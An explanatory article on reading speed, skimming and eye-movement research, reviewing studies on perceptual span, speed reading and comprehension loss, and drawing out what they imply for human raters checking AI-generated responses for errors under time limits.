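# What readers miss when they skim or speed-read, and what this means for people who rate AI-generated text

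## What counts as reading, skimming and understanding a text?

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters, to judge the text their models generate. A rater typically sees a prompt (the question or instruction given to the model) and two responses, and has a few minutes to decide which response is better. The company can then use that choice to train the model further or to compare it with other models.

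To make this decision, the rater has to understand what the prompt asked for, follow what each response states, and work out whether the statements agree with each other, with any document that came with the prompt, and with the facts. A rater can do the first two without doing the third. Someone who has glanced through two responses can often tell what each is about and which looks more complete, without noticing that a date in the third paragraph is wrong.

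Psychologists use "reading" to mean going through a text sentence by sentence in order to understand it. Skimming means moving through it faster to get the general idea, and leaving parts unread. Scanning means looking for a particular word or name without trying to understand the text around it. Unlike these terms, "speed reading" includes the claim that a person can learn to read much faster without losing any comprehension.

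Researchers express the speed of all these activities in words per minute (wpm), the number of words in the text divided by the minutes spent on it. The count includes words the reader never looked at, so very high speeds are easy to reach. In his 2019 review *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert gives the example of a Dutch newspaper with about 40,000 words in each edition. A subscriber who spends an hour on it has a calculated speed of 667 wpm. His own article had about 35,000 words including references, so someone who reads only the abstract, in about 50 seconds, has a calculated speed of 42,000 wpm.

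Carver, a reading researcher, thought of these activities as gears, each with its own speed: 138 words per minute for memorising a text, 200 for learning it, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning. Brysbaert found good evidence only for the division between reading and scanning. When people scan for a word, their eyes make longer jumps and slow down much less for rare words, as if they were checking what the words look like and ignoring what they mean. He suspects that skimming may not be a separate activity, and that skimmers may alternate between reading normally and skipping text, but he adds that nobody had yet tested this. If he is right, someone who skims a response will miss any error in the parts they skip, but is as likely as an ordinary reader to notice one in the parts they read.

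### How fast people normally read

Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. A minority of the studies used other European languages. At that rate, a rater who doesn't pause to check anything needs about three minutes and twenty seconds to read two 400-word responses once.

The figure for fiction, 260 wpm, is much less reliable. It comes from a separate study in which 48 keen readers, 14 of them with doctorates, timed themselves on whatever book they were going to read next. Still, the difference from non-fiction is about what one would expect, given that fiction uses shorter words. To estimate reading speed for an English text, Brysbaert suggests multiplying 238 by 4.6, the average number of letters in a non-fiction word, and dividing by the text's average word length. This gives 215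 wpm for his own article, which averages 5.1 letters a word. Technical responses full of long words should slow raters down in the same way.

Many textbooks give 300 wpm as the normal rate, but the evidence behind that figure is somewhat weak. Some of the early measurements came from students reading an interesting novel, or from tests of under two minutes on paragraphs easy enough for primary-school children. An influential table by the eye-movement researcher Keith Rayner listed ten skilled readers who averaged 308 wpm and seem to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rayner had co-written two other papers at about the same time, with much larger groups and rates from 190 to 265 wpm, but the textbooks used the result from the ten fast readers. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021), a later study that Brysbaert worked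 on, measured 269 wpm when people read silently at their own pace. That is somewhat above Brysbaert's average but within the normal range, and still well below 300.

The range matters more than the average for anyone who wants to set a time limit. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 wpm, so one rater may need 70% more time than another for the same page. Individual tests show wider ranges. *How efficient is translation in language testing?* reports a mean of 228 wpm on its reading test, with rates from 100 to 663 even after the researchers removed times that looked too fast or too slow. The fastest readers were presumably skimming. Brysbaert found little evidence that people who naturally read fast understand more or less than people who naturally read slowly, but that finding compares different people and doesn't show what happens when one person speeds up.

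People read more slowly in a second language. In the studies that Brysbaert reviews, fairly proficient Dutch speakers read 10% to 17% more slowly in English. Japanese university students with six years of school English were much slower on easy passages. Those who could answer more than three quarters of the questions read at 139 wpm, and the rest read at 61 wpm. A time limit that suits native speakers could run out while readers like these are still partway through the first response.

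The 238 wpm figure may also be a poor guide to how fast raters can work, because Brysbaert wanted the rate at which people read for understanding or for fun. He therefore left out studies of proofreading and of studying a text for its facts, as well as an old type of speed test that is closer to a rater's job than ordinary reading is. In this test, readers have to mark the one word towards the end of each short paragraph that spoils the sense. University students managed about 309 wpm on very easy paragraphs, but only 212 wpm and between 130 and 154 wpm on two tests with harder, college-level paragraphs. These readers knew that every paragraph contained exactly one bad word and roughly where it would be. A rater doesn't know how many errors a text contains or where they are, so even the lower figures may overstate how fast a person can check a text.

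### How researchers test understanding

Researchers mostly test what a reader took in by asking multiple-choice or true-or-false questions afterwards. Some ask people to write a summary or everything they remember. The type of test affects how people read as well as how they score. People taking the Nelson-Denny, a standard American test, usually read its passages at about 250 words per minute. Brysbaert recounts that the rate fell to 93 when two researchers told participants they would have to answer without looking back.

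Tests also differ in the kinds of questions they use. A gist question is about the text's main point or the writer's purpose, a detail question is about one particular statement, and an inference question is about something the text implies without stating it. Two studies may both report "comprehension" but use quite different mixtures of the three. Assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a label is called the jingle fallacy, as in the title of *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* (Lee, Godwin and Drieghe, 2024).

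It also matters whether readers know the question beforehand. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, Chinese students saw each question before reading an English passage to answer it. They got 78% right, and did about equally well on questions about details and questions about the gist. A rater looking for errors has no such question beforehand, and any sentence might be wrong.

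In sentence verification tests, readers judge whether a sentence matches what they have just read. Some sentences are copied from the passage, some paraphrase it, and some stay close to its wording but change the meaning. In *Middle-schoolers' reading and lexical-semantic processing depth*, 50 middle-school pupils judged about 65% of the copied sentences correctly, but only 28% to 30% of those with a changed meaning. If each item called for a yes or a no, as such tests normally do, the pupils accepted about seven in ten of the altered sentences. They were children working from memory, so the figure does not carry over to adults with the text in front of them. But subtle errors in AI responses are also small changes that leave a sentence looking right, and most of the test formats above would never show whether readers notice them.

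Whatever the format, a score means little unless we know what people would have scored without reading. Part of that score would come from guessing. If a reader knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *g* of getting each one right, the expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). A score of 70% therefore implies that the reader knew 60% of the answers if each question had four options (*g* = 0.25), but only 40% if the questions were true-or-false (*g* = 0.5).

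The formula assumes that people guess blindly, but they seldom do, because they know things about the world and can often see which option sounds right. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz and colleagues (1990) gave college students the reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, without the passages. The students still scored well above chance. Those who did well also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the test measured, to a substantial degree, something other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin disputed that conclusion, and *The SAT Reading Task in Question* is a reply to them.

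The dispute was over what the scores mean. It is much less controversial that people can answer some of these questions without the text. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, treat this as reasonably well established, even for carefully made tests. Education Week (1994) reported on a trial in which students without the passages beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had read them. The gap on individual questions was at most 21 percentage points, which is a small benefit from reading the passage.

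Researchers can write better questions and check them on people who haven't read the text. Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2025) did this for *PoTeC*, a German collection of eye-movement recordings. They wrote three questions on each of 12 textbook passages and put them to 35 people who had never seen the passages. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. These people scored 30% to 35% on the biology questions and 19% to 21% on the physics questions, both significantly below comparable students who had read the texts. A high score on these questions therefore does show that a person read at least some of the text. Without such a check, a person can turn pages very fast, answer from general knowledge and appear to have understood. This is one way a speed-reading course can look better than it is.

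### Five kinds of error

A perfect comprehension score does not show that a rater has done the job. Comprehension questions test whether a reader knows what a text states, not whether the reader can tell if it is true. A rater can understand a false sentence completely, answer every question about it, and still not notice that it is false. To notice, the rater has to compare the sentence with other information, and which information they need depends on the error.

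Suppose a user gives a model a town library's annual report and asks for a short summary with some background. The report states that e-book loans rose from 12,000 to 15,000 and that loans of printed books fell by 4%, but it gives no reasons for either change. The response might go wrong in any of these ways.

| Kind of error | Invented example | What the reader must compare the sentence with |
|---|---|---|
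| Slip of wording: a mistake in spelling, grammar or choice of word | "The new opening hours had little affect on loans." | The reader's own knowledge of the language |
| Internal contradiction: two statements in the response that cannot both be true | The opening mentions "a rise in e-book loans"; the last paragraph mentions "the fall in e-book loans". | Another sentence in the same response |
| Misstatement of a supplied source: the source covers the point, and the response gets it wrong | "Loans of printed books fell by 14%." | The passage in the source that deals with the point |
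| False fact: a statement that is wrong about the world | "Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1550s." (It was the 1450s.) | What the reader already knows, or a reliable reference |
| Unsupported claim: a statement for which the given source or cited evidence provides no backing, true or not | "E-book loans rose because more commuters now read on their phones." | The whole of the source or cited evidence |

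The categories overlap (the 14% is also false), but the errors take very different amounts of work to catch. A reader who knows the language can see from the sentence alone that "affect" is the wrong word. The two sentences about e-books are each grammatical and plausible alone, so a reader notices the contradiction only if they still remember the first sentence when they reach the second, or if something prompts them to look back. To check the 14%, the rater has to open the report and find the right line. Gutenberg's date is not in the report. A rater who knows it may stop at once, but one who doesn't has no reason to stop unless they routinely look up dates.

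The claim about commuters takes the most work to check. One line in the report is enough to show that the 14% is wrong, but to be sure that the report gives no reason for the rise, a rater has to read all of it, or search it well enough to be confident that nothing is there. The claim may well be true, which makes its lack of support in the report easier to miss. A rater who knows that plenty of commuters read on their phones will find the sentence reasonable and move on, much as the students without passages picked sensible answers about texts they had never seen.

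## What limits how fast a person can read?

Reading takes time partly because the eyes pick up only a little text at once, and partly because the reader has to recognise the words and work out what they mean together. Experiments that separate the two suggest that reading speed depends more on recognising and understanding words, which is much harder to speed up. Larger print or practice at using peripheral vision would therefore probably not let raters read much faster.

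### What the eyes do

A reader's eyes move along a line of print in jumps, though the movement feels smooth. Researchers call each jump a saccade and each rest between jumps a fixation. For skilled readers of English, Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, gives averages of 225 to 250 milliseconds (ms) per fixation and seven to nine letters, or about a word, per saccade.

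A saccade in reading lasts about 20 to 35 ms. During it, the reader keeps processing the words from the last fixation but takes in nothing new, because the eyes are moving too fast to see more than a blur and the brain suppresses even that. At these rates, someone who reads a 400-word response at Brysbaert's average of 238 wpm makes about 370 fixations.

Readers skip about 30% of words, most of them short. Rayner reports that they fixate about 85% of content words (nouns, verbs and the like) but only about 35% of function words such as "the" and "of". They look directly at words of two or three letters about a quarter of the time, and at words of eight letters or more nearly always, sometimes twice. Researchers generally agree that readers still identify a skipped word, during the fixation before it, because it is short or easy to predict from context.

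Between 10% and 15% of saccades go backwards. Most of these regressions return to the previous word, but when the text is difficult or the reader has lost track of the meaning, the eyes may go back much further. Difficult text also makes fixations longer and forward saccades shorter. A dense technical response therefore slows a rater down in several ways, even before the rater stops to check anything.

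### How much text one fixation covers

Vision is sharp only in the fovea, an area at the centre of the retina that covers about two degrees of the visual field. *Effects of Normative Aging on Eye Movements during Reading*, a review of how reading changes with age, describes a steep decline in acuity outside it. At a normal reading distance, two degrees cover only six to eight letters, so a reader sees about one word clearly at a time.

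According to Rayner, readers often have the impression that they can clearly see a whole line or even a whole page, but this is an illusion. He and George McConkie developed a way to demonstrate it in the 1970s. An eye tracker follows the reader's gaze, and a computer shows normal text only within a set number of characters of wherever the reader is looking. Outside this window, the reader sees x's or the wrong letters. Experimenters compare windows of different sizes to find the smallest one that lets people read at their normal speed. That window marks the perceptual span, the stretch of text around a fixation that affects reading in any way.

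For skilled readers of English, the span extends three or four characters to the left of the fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. When people can see only the word they are looking at and the next one, with similar-looking letters replacing everything else, they slow down by only about 10% and don't realise that the rest of the line is nonsense. With one more word visible on the right, they hardly slow down.

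Readers get no information from the line below the one they are reading, although people searching a page for a target can. A rater looking for a particular name may well spot it a line away, but a rater who is reading won't notice a wrong date there, so feeling that they have seen a whole paragraph isn't evidence that they have read it.

The span of 14 or 15 characters varies a good deal between readers and methods. In *Correlational analysis of distinct contributions and overlaps*, a 2026 study with 30 readers, the average span was 8.87 letters and individual spans ranged from 2 to 18.

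Readers can recognise words in only part of the perceptual span. In its outer part, they mostly pick up where the spaces are, and so how long the coming words are, which helps them aim the next saccade. The part where they can recognise words, called the word-identification span, extends three to four letters to the left of the fixation and six to seven to the right, according to *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*.

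*Identifying the visual and linguistic sources of reading efficiency* (Schotter, Milligan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to measure the two spans separately. In one version of the moving window, the computer fills the spaces between words outside the window with x's but keeps the letters, so the reader loses the layout of the line. In the other, it replaces the letters with x's but keeps the spaces, so the reader can see where the next words are but not what they are. An earlier study using these methods found spans of about 14 characters for the layout and about 7 for the words.

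Readers start processing the next word before they look at it. To measure how much this helps, experimenters display a different word or a string of letters in place of a word until the reader's eyes cross an invisible boundary just before it. The computer then swaps in the correct word during the saccade, when the reader can't see the change. Rayner reports that people spend 30 to 50 ms less on a word if they had a correct preview of it. They get mostly letters and sounds from the preview. For example, previewing "tune" doesn't help people read "song", a word related in meaning, although looking directly at "tune" first does. The benefit of a preview shrinks or disappears when the word they are looking at is difficult.

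The moving-mask experiment does the reverse of the moving-window experiment: the computer covers the letters at the centre of vision, for instance the seven around the point of fixation, and leaves the rest of the line visible. People then find reading very difficult, if not impossible, because side vision can't replace looking directly at the words. Some speed-reading courses nevertheless claim to train people to take in whole lines or blocks of text.

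### Is eyesight the main limit?

The mask shows that people need sharp vision to read, but it doesn't show that blurred side vision keeps the span so small. In *Parafoveal magnification*, Miellet, O'Donnell and Sereno (2009) tested whether it does. After each eye movement, their computer redrew the sentence so that letters grew larger the further they were from where the reader was looking, which more than made up for the lost sharpness. If people moved their eyes only because side vision is poor, they could have read a whole sentence in a single fixation.

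Forty people read 160 sentences, each on a single line, some in normal print and some magnified. They took 2.00 seconds per sentence in normal print and 2.08 in magnified print, not a reliable difference. Their saccades were longer on the screen in magnified print but covered about the same number of characters, 7.6 against 8.3.

Miellet and colleagues also tested normal and magnified print with moving windows. With both, saccades kept their usual length when readers could see 14 or 21 characters to the right, but shortened when they could see only 7. Magnification did not widen the span, and the researchers concluded that attention limits it more than acuity does.

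There are some reasons for caution. Average sentence times ranged only from 1.95 to 2.14 seconds across all conditions, so the estimate of the span rests on saccade length rather than reading speed. The readers also had nearly two decades of experience with ordinary print but only about a hundred sentences of practice with magnified text. Miellet and colleagues showed that clearer side vision gives no immediate help, but they think several hours of training might be beneficial.

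Studies of vanishing text measure how long a word must stay visible for people to read it. In these experiments, which Rayner also reviews, each word disappears about 60 ms after the reader fixates it. People still read at close to their normal speed. They keep looking at the blank space after the word has gone, and they look for longer if the word was rare. Since nothing is left to see, the extra time must go on recognising the word. The eyes apparently need only about a quarter of a normal fixation to pick up the letters.

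This doesn't mean that people could read four times as fast by moving their eyes sooner. Reading suffers if the next word to the right also disappears, so people use the later part of a fixation to start processing what comes next. They also need time to prepare the next eye movement. In simple tasks, locating a target and starting a saccade towards it takes 175 to 200 ms, which is most of a normal fixation. It might therefore seem that eye movement control, rather than understanding, limits reading speed.

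Rayner and Alexander Pollatsek tested whether the eyes move to a fixed rhythm by holding back the text for a varying time at the start of each fixation. A large share of fixations lengthened with the delay, which would not have happened with a fixed rhythm, though some seemed to follow a plan made in advance. Readers mostly wait to move their eyes until they have processed the word in front of them, and they prepare the next saccade while processing it.

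Differences between people suggest the same thing. Schotter and colleagues measured both spans in 50 deaf people who used American Sign Language and 109 hearing people who didn't sign. In both groups, faster readers could recognise words further from the fixation point. The relationship was weaker for the perceptual span, as expected if reading speed depends more on recognising words than on seeing where they are. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since people who recognise words quickly may have attention to spare for the next one.

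The appearance of a text still matters. An awkward font lengthens fixations, and removing the spaces between words slows reading by 30% to 50%. A badly formatted response can therefore slow a rater considerably. But once the print is clear, making it clearer won't help much, because the reader already spends most of each fixation on something other than seeing.

### What readers gain by looking back

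If one saccade in eight goes backwards, a reader who made no such regressions might finish somewhat sooner. In *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014) tested what happens when readers cannot reread. A computer replaced each word with x's as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it, so people could look back but found only x's. Like speed-reading apps that flash up words one at a time, this trailing mask gives the reader only one look at each word.

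Some of the sentences were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. In a sentence like "While the cook stirred the soup boiled over," most people first take "the soup" to be what the cook stirred, get stuck at "boiled", and have to start again. When the words stayed visible, people who had looked back answered 75% of the comprehension questions correctly. When the mask hid the earlier words, accuracy after looking back fell to about chance. The mask also made people do worse on unambiguous sentences.

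Some of the drop in comprehension may come from differences between the sentences being compared. People look back less often when the earlier words are masked, so the regressions that remained may have come from the sentences that confused them most. The researchers' published data record (Schotter, Tran and Rayner, 2015) also lists a second set of sentences, each containing a word with two meanings, that they did not analyse for the paper. The exact size of the effect may therefore not carry over to ordinary prose. Still, readers often look back because they need to, and many fail to understand the sentence if they can't.

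People also seem to adjust to a more demanding task by looking back. Weiss and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior*, found that readers who had to understand more changed how much they reread, but not how they first read the text. Raters who want to be more careful will probably do the same. If the time limit allows only one pass, they can't make this adjustment, and they lose their best chance of catching an internal contradiction.

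### The voice in the head

Most hearing people have some experience of an inner voice when they read, but it doesn't have to keep to the pace of speech. Brysbaert's averages are 238 wpm for silent reading and 183 wpm for reading aloud. These figures count against advocates of speed reading, who often treat the inner voice as a bad habit that holds readers to the speed of talking. Rayner also gives longer fixations for reading aloud, 275 to 325 ms, and explains that the eyes often have to wait so they don't get too far ahead of the voice.

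Subvocalisation, in which the muscles used for speech make small movements, is different from inner speech, the use of sound in the mind, which can happen with or without movement. In his *Chapter 4 Endnotes*, the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg suggests a test in which people hold a pencil between their teeth, or keep repeating "cola" aloud, while deciding whether "stone" rhymes with "blown" and "pint" with "mint". They can still judge the rhymes, although they can't be saying the words under their breath. Someone who has trained their lips to stay still may therefore be using just as much inner speech as before.

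In *Subvocalization and reading for meaning* (1980), Slowiaczek and Clifton kept people from subvocalising by having them keep saying something irrelevant aloud while they read or listened to short passages. The readers still remembered individual ideas, but they did worse when they had to combine ideas from different parts of a passage. Talking didn't hurt the listeners' understanding, which makes it more likely that the readers did worse because they lost their inner speech, and not just because talking is distracting. Inner speech may help readers by keeping the exact words available long enough to connect them with later ones.

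If that is right, a rater who suppresses inner speech may still understand each point in a response but be worse at noticing when two of them conflict. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't use planted contradictions.

Deaf readers show that people can read fast without relying on sound. Schotter and colleagues describe earlier research in which deaf signers, particularly those who learned to sign early, read faster than hearing people and understood just as much, even though they don't automatically call up strong sound-based versions of the words. The deaf group in the 2026 study also read significantly faster. They had learned to sign at 1.3 years old on average, so they had decades of practice with a visual language. These findings don't show that hearing adults could do the same by suppressing the inner voice they have always read with. The deaf readers also still moved their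 eyes along the line and recognised words within a limited span, as hearing readers do.

### Why 1,000 words a minute doesn't fit

These limits keep reading speeds far below those that speed-reading courses advertise. Even Rayner's ten fast readers in *Eye movements in reading and information processing* (1998) averaged 308 words per minute, with a mean fixation of 216 ms and a mean saccade of 8.1 characters.

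If each saccade takes 28 ms, a fixation and the saccade after it last 244 ms together, and a reader makes about 246 fixations a minute. At 308 wpm, the reader covers 1.25 words per fixation. If an average word takes up six characters including the space after it, these readers advanced about 7.5 characters with each fixation. This is slightly less than the length of their saccades, as expected if some saccades went backwards.

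Reading speed in words per minute is fixations per minute times the characters gained per fixation, divided by the characters per word. To read faster, a reader has to gain more characters per fixation or make shorter fixations. The table shows what each speed would require if the reader changed only one of these.

| Reading speed | Words per fixation, with fixations of 216 ms | Characters per fixation, with fixations of 216 ms | Length of fixation, with a gain of 7.5 characters each time |
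|---|---|---|---|
| 238 wpm | 1.0 | 6 | 287 ms |
| 308 wpm | 1.25 | 7.5 | 216 ms |
| 500 wpm | 2.0 | 12 | 122 ms |
| 1,000 wpm | 4.1 | 24 | 47 ms |

To read 1,000 words per minute with ordinary fixations, a reader would have to take in about four words, or 24 characters, per fixation. The word-identification span extends only about 7 characters to the right of the fixation point. Even counting another 4 on the left, it covers about 11 characters, less than half of the 24 needed.

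Shorter fixations don't solve the problem. In the vanishing-text experiments, people needed to see a word for 60 ms, so a 47 ms fixation is too short. It is also far too short to prepare a saccade in the usual way. Combining shorter fixations with more characters per fixation doesn't help much either, because a reader who somehow gained 15 characters at a time would still have to cut each fixation to 122 ms.

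The same numbers give a rough upper limit on reading speed. At 246 fixations a minute, a reader who could place the 11-character spans end to end, with no overlap, split words or looking back, would read about 450 wpm. Nobody reads this neatly, so the real limit for recognising every word should be lower for most people.

These are estimates based on average word length and average values for fixations and spans, which vary a lot. They also treat every saccade as lasting 28 ms. Saccades that cover more distance take longer, so the estimates make high speeds look slightly easier than they are.

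The biggest assumption is that the reader must see every word well enough to recognise it. People can fill in predictable words without seeing them clearly, and someone who knows a subject can guess much of a text about it. Guessing works reasonably well for getting the gist but poorly for finding errors, because errors are often places where the text differs from what the reader would have guessed.

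Even a large increase in a reader's span would probably bring only a modest gain in speed. Schotter and colleagues collected 55 samples of readers from earlier studies, including children, students, older adults and second-language readers, and found that each extra character of span was associated with about 9.5 more words per minute. If that relationship held at higher speeds, going from 250 to 1,000 wpm would take a span nearly 80 characters wider, about the length of a full line of print. This extrapolation is only a rough illustration, since the samples come nowhere near such speeds and the relationship may not be causal.

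Eliminating saccades, as apps that flash words in one place try to do, would save at most 28 ms of each 244 ms cycle, or about a ninth of the time.

In *So much to read, so little time*, a review of speed-reading research, Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) consider it unlikely that people could go from about 250 words per minute to 500 or 750 and still understand a text as well. They think people can learn to read faster without losing comprehension by practising reading and getting better at the language, for example by learning more words. That makes sense if recognising words is what takes the time, but a larger vocabulary takes years to build and won't help a rater who has two minutes left. In practice, a rater with too little time to read normally will have to leave some words unread.

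## What do people lose when they skim?

Researchers study what skimmers leave unread by tracking the same people's eyes as they read some texts properly and skim others. Soltan, Warrington and colleagues did this in *Reading and skimming clinical information* (2025) with 28 fourth-year medical students and short descriptions of patients. The students averaged 202 words per minute when they read to understand and 471 when they skimmed for the gist.

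The students gained this speed almost entirely by looking at fewer places. They made 83 fixations on each description when reading and 38 when skimming, while the average fixation shortened only from 214 to 193 ms. Judging by the speeds and times, each description was about 73 words long, so they made slightly more than one fixation per word when reading and about one for every two words when skimming. Their skimming speed was slightly above the rough limit of 450 wpm for recognising every word, so the average skimmer almost certainly missed some.

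The students also reread much less when they skimmed, making 11 backward eye movements per description instead of 27. In another experiment, which used single sentences, Soltan and colleagues found that skimming cut the time students spent on words during their first pass by 19% and the time they spent on those words later by 73%. A skimmer may therefore keep a misunderstanding that an ordinary reader would correct by rereading.

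Some of this difference comes from what the students expected. They had to answer a question about a detail after every text they read, but a question about the gist after only about one in five of the texts they skimmed. The figures therefore show how people move their eyes when they need only the gist, and people who skim because they are short of time may do it differently.

In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) had sixty Swedish speakers read some texts normally, read others very thoroughly, skim some, and check the rest for spelling mistakes. Each text was 146 words long. Participants set their own pace and answered five multiple-choice questions after each text. When they skimmed, they took about 43% less time than in normal reading, made saccades (eye jumps) about 9% longer, and got an average of 0.69 fewer questions right. When they read thoroughly, they took about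 32% longer and got 0.35 more right. They spent much of the extra time going back to earlier lines.

In the spelling task, people took about 29% longer than in normal reading and looked longer at each word, but they got 0.72 fewer questions right, about as bad as skimming. The texts contained no misspellings, so finding errors didn't distract them. Extra time evidently doesn't help people understand a text if they spend it on the letters. A rater who slowly checks a response for one kind of fault might lose track of the content in the same way, though nobody in this experiment was checking facts.

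### Is skimming just reading less of the text?

If Brysbaert is right that skimmers alternate between reading normally and skipping, they should process the words they look at the way ordinary readers do. Researchers can test this with rare words, which people normally look at for longer. If skimmers don't spend this extra time on a rare word, they probably haven't processed it fully.

Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, measured how long 32 people looked at rare and common words in 40 edited Wikipedia articles. Some of these words were blue, like links, and the rest were black. When people read for comprehension, they looked at rare black words for 246 ms and common ones for 212 ms. When they skimmed, the times were 205 and 204 ms. Skimmers still looked longer at rare words when the words were blue, at 221 ms compared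 with 201 ms for common ones. They seem to have only partly processed the black words, even when they looked straight at them.

The evidence on single words is mixed, as other results are more favourable to Brysbaert's idea. Strukelj and Niehorster found that skimmers did spend longer on rare words, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that Just and Carpenter had found the same, though the effect was smaller than in normal reading. Fitzsimmons and colleagues had everyone read normally before skimming, to avoid disturbing their ordinary reading, so practice or tiredness may have affected the skimming results.

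Soltan and colleagues tested more directly whether skimmers take in what a sentence means. They gave 20 medical students a mix of accurate statements and inaccurate ones, such as the claim that type 2 diabetes can cause "panda eyes" (bruising around the eyes). When the students read for comprehension, they spent 410 ms longer rereading inaccurate statements than accurate ones. When they skimmed, the difference was only 74 ms and was not reliable. The researchers concluded that skimmers connected the statements less well with their medical knowledge.

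However, the researchers never asked whether a statement was correct, so the extra time doesn't show how many errors the students noticed. Relative to their usual rereading time, the increases were 24% and 16%, which are fairly close, and with only 20 students a small effect of skimming would be hard to detect. Still, these students were reading short sentences on their own subject, and skimming clearly reduced how much they reread the incorrect ones.

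### Gist and detail

Just, Masson and Carpenter ran one of the best-known comparisons of fast and normal reading in 1980. Their normal readers read at about 250 words per minute, while untrained skimmers and graduates of a speed-reading course read at 600 to 700. They used easy and technical texts and asked about the gist and the details. The fast readers came closest to the normal readers on the gist of the easy texts, and did worse on details and on technical material.

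The eye-movement records help explain why the fast readers missed details. These readers generally couldn't answer a question about a detail unless their eyes had landed on or very near it. This is expected given the small word-identification span. Readers can often work out the gist from other sentences, because writers repeat it and the rest of the text depends on it, but a date or a percentage may appear only once.

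Raters who skim probably lose more in technical responses, where it is harder to fill in the skipped parts from general knowledge.

### Do skimmers protect what matters?

People who skim presumably hope to miss only the less important parts. Researchers disagree about whether they succeed, and Duggan and Payne review the evidence in *Text Skimming* (2009) before adding their own. In *Cognitive processes in skimming stories* (1982), Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds and then judge whether statements agreed with the text. Other readers had rated how important each statement was, and Masson made the false statements by changing the meaning of true ones. As people read faster, their accuracy fell by about the same amount on important statements, unimportant statements, and inferences.

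Carver (1984) found similar losses for main points and details with 100-word passages. Dyson and Haselgrove (2000) had people read texts of about 500 words, either at their normal speed or about twice as fast. People remembered general information better than specific details at both speeds, and reading faster didn't widen the gap. Skimmers who remember the main points better than the details may therefore still have lost as much of the main points by skimming, since people reading at normal speed also remember the main points better.

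Duggan and Payne point out a problem with comparing losses in this way. Masson's measure of accuracy was d′ ("d-prime"), defined as

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true statements a person accepts, *F* is the share of false statements they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell true statements from false ones. After normal reading of stories, Masson's readers scored about 2.2 on important statements and 1.8 on unimportant ones.

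Suppose skimming lowered both d′ scores by 1.0. For someone with no bias towards either answer, the share of correct judgments would fall from 86% to 73% on important statements, and from 82% to 66% on unimportant ones. The same loss in d′ would therefore produce different losses in percentage points, and it isn't obvious which scale better reflects what people have lost. So we can't tell from a finding of "equal losses" whether skimmers protect important content.

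Duggan and Payne avoided this problem by asking whether, when time is short, skimming a whole text is better than reading part of it at normal speed. They gave 32 students two articles of about 3,200 words, each divided into 11 pages with headings. The students had a little over five minutes per article, so they would have needed to read at 600 wpm to finish. For one article, they could move freely between pages. For the other, they could open only half the pages and had to read them in order at normal speed. They then judged whether 54 statements about the whole article were true. Half of the statements had been altered to make them false.

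| Type of statement | Skimmed everything: true statements accepted | Skimmed everything: altered statements accepted | Read half: true statements accepted | Read half: altered statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 83% | 28% | 67% | 29% |
| Unimportant | 70% | 40% | 61% | 32% |
| Inference | 77% | 31% | 68% | 27% |

In Duggan and Payne's experiment, skimming gave a clear advantage over reading half the text on important statements, but no reliable advantage on unimportant ones or inferences. This is compatible with Masson's result, because Masson compared skimming with reading everything. Duggan and Payne had repeated Masson's comparison in an earlier study and found equal losses of main points and details. People who skim appear to miss some of both, but if they don't have time to read everything, skimming gets them more of the main points than reading half the text would.

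Skimming may also work better on longer texts. A 3,200-word article has sections and headings that help people decide where to look, while a 100-word passage gives them little to choose from. Most single AI responses are much shorter than 3,200 words, so raters may benefit less from skimming than these students did.

### How skimmers choose what to read

Skimmers might do better than people who read half the text because they recognise what matters, or just because they see some of every part. Duggan and Payne tested this by showing a comparison group only the first or second half of every paragraph, with the rest replaced by X's. The skimmers' advantage mostly disappeared. On important statements, skimmers had a d′ of 1.42, compared with 1.27 for people who saw only first halves and 1.21 for people who saw only second halves, and the differences were not reliable. Much of the benefit of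 skimming may therefore come from reading some of every part of the text.

The skimmers' advantage also depended on how easily they could move between pages. When Duggan and Payne arranged the pages in a hierarchy that people could only move up and down, skimmers did no better than people who read half the text. When the researchers added links between related pages, skimmers again did better on important statements.

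Duggan and Payne think that skimmers satisfice, which means they accept something good enough without looking for the best option. A skimmer starts a paragraph, reads on while it seems useful enough, and jumps to the next one when it doesn't. The eye-movement data fit this account. People spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of the page, and more on earlier pages. They usually went through the pages in order and rarely returned to one.

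Strukelj and Niehorster found instead that skimmers spread their time fairly evenly over a page. But their texts were only 146 words long and readers had no time limit, so they had less reason to stop before the end. If raters behave like Duggan and Payne's students, they will be most likely to miss errors near the end of a long response, particularly when they are running out of time.

Skimmers also use visual cues. In the experiment by Fitzsimmons and colleagues where people couldn't click on links, skimmers skipped about half of the blue words they were tested on and about two thirds of the black ones. When people read for comprehension, colour didn't reliably affect how often they skipped the words.

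It is less clear whether these cues lead people to the right sentences. In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* (Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2022), one group rated how important each sentence was to a Wikipedia article, and another group read or skimmed the articles. The second group spent longer on the sentences rated important, but the difference was smaller when they skimmed. This suggests that skimmers are worse at recognising important sentences, even with links to guide them.

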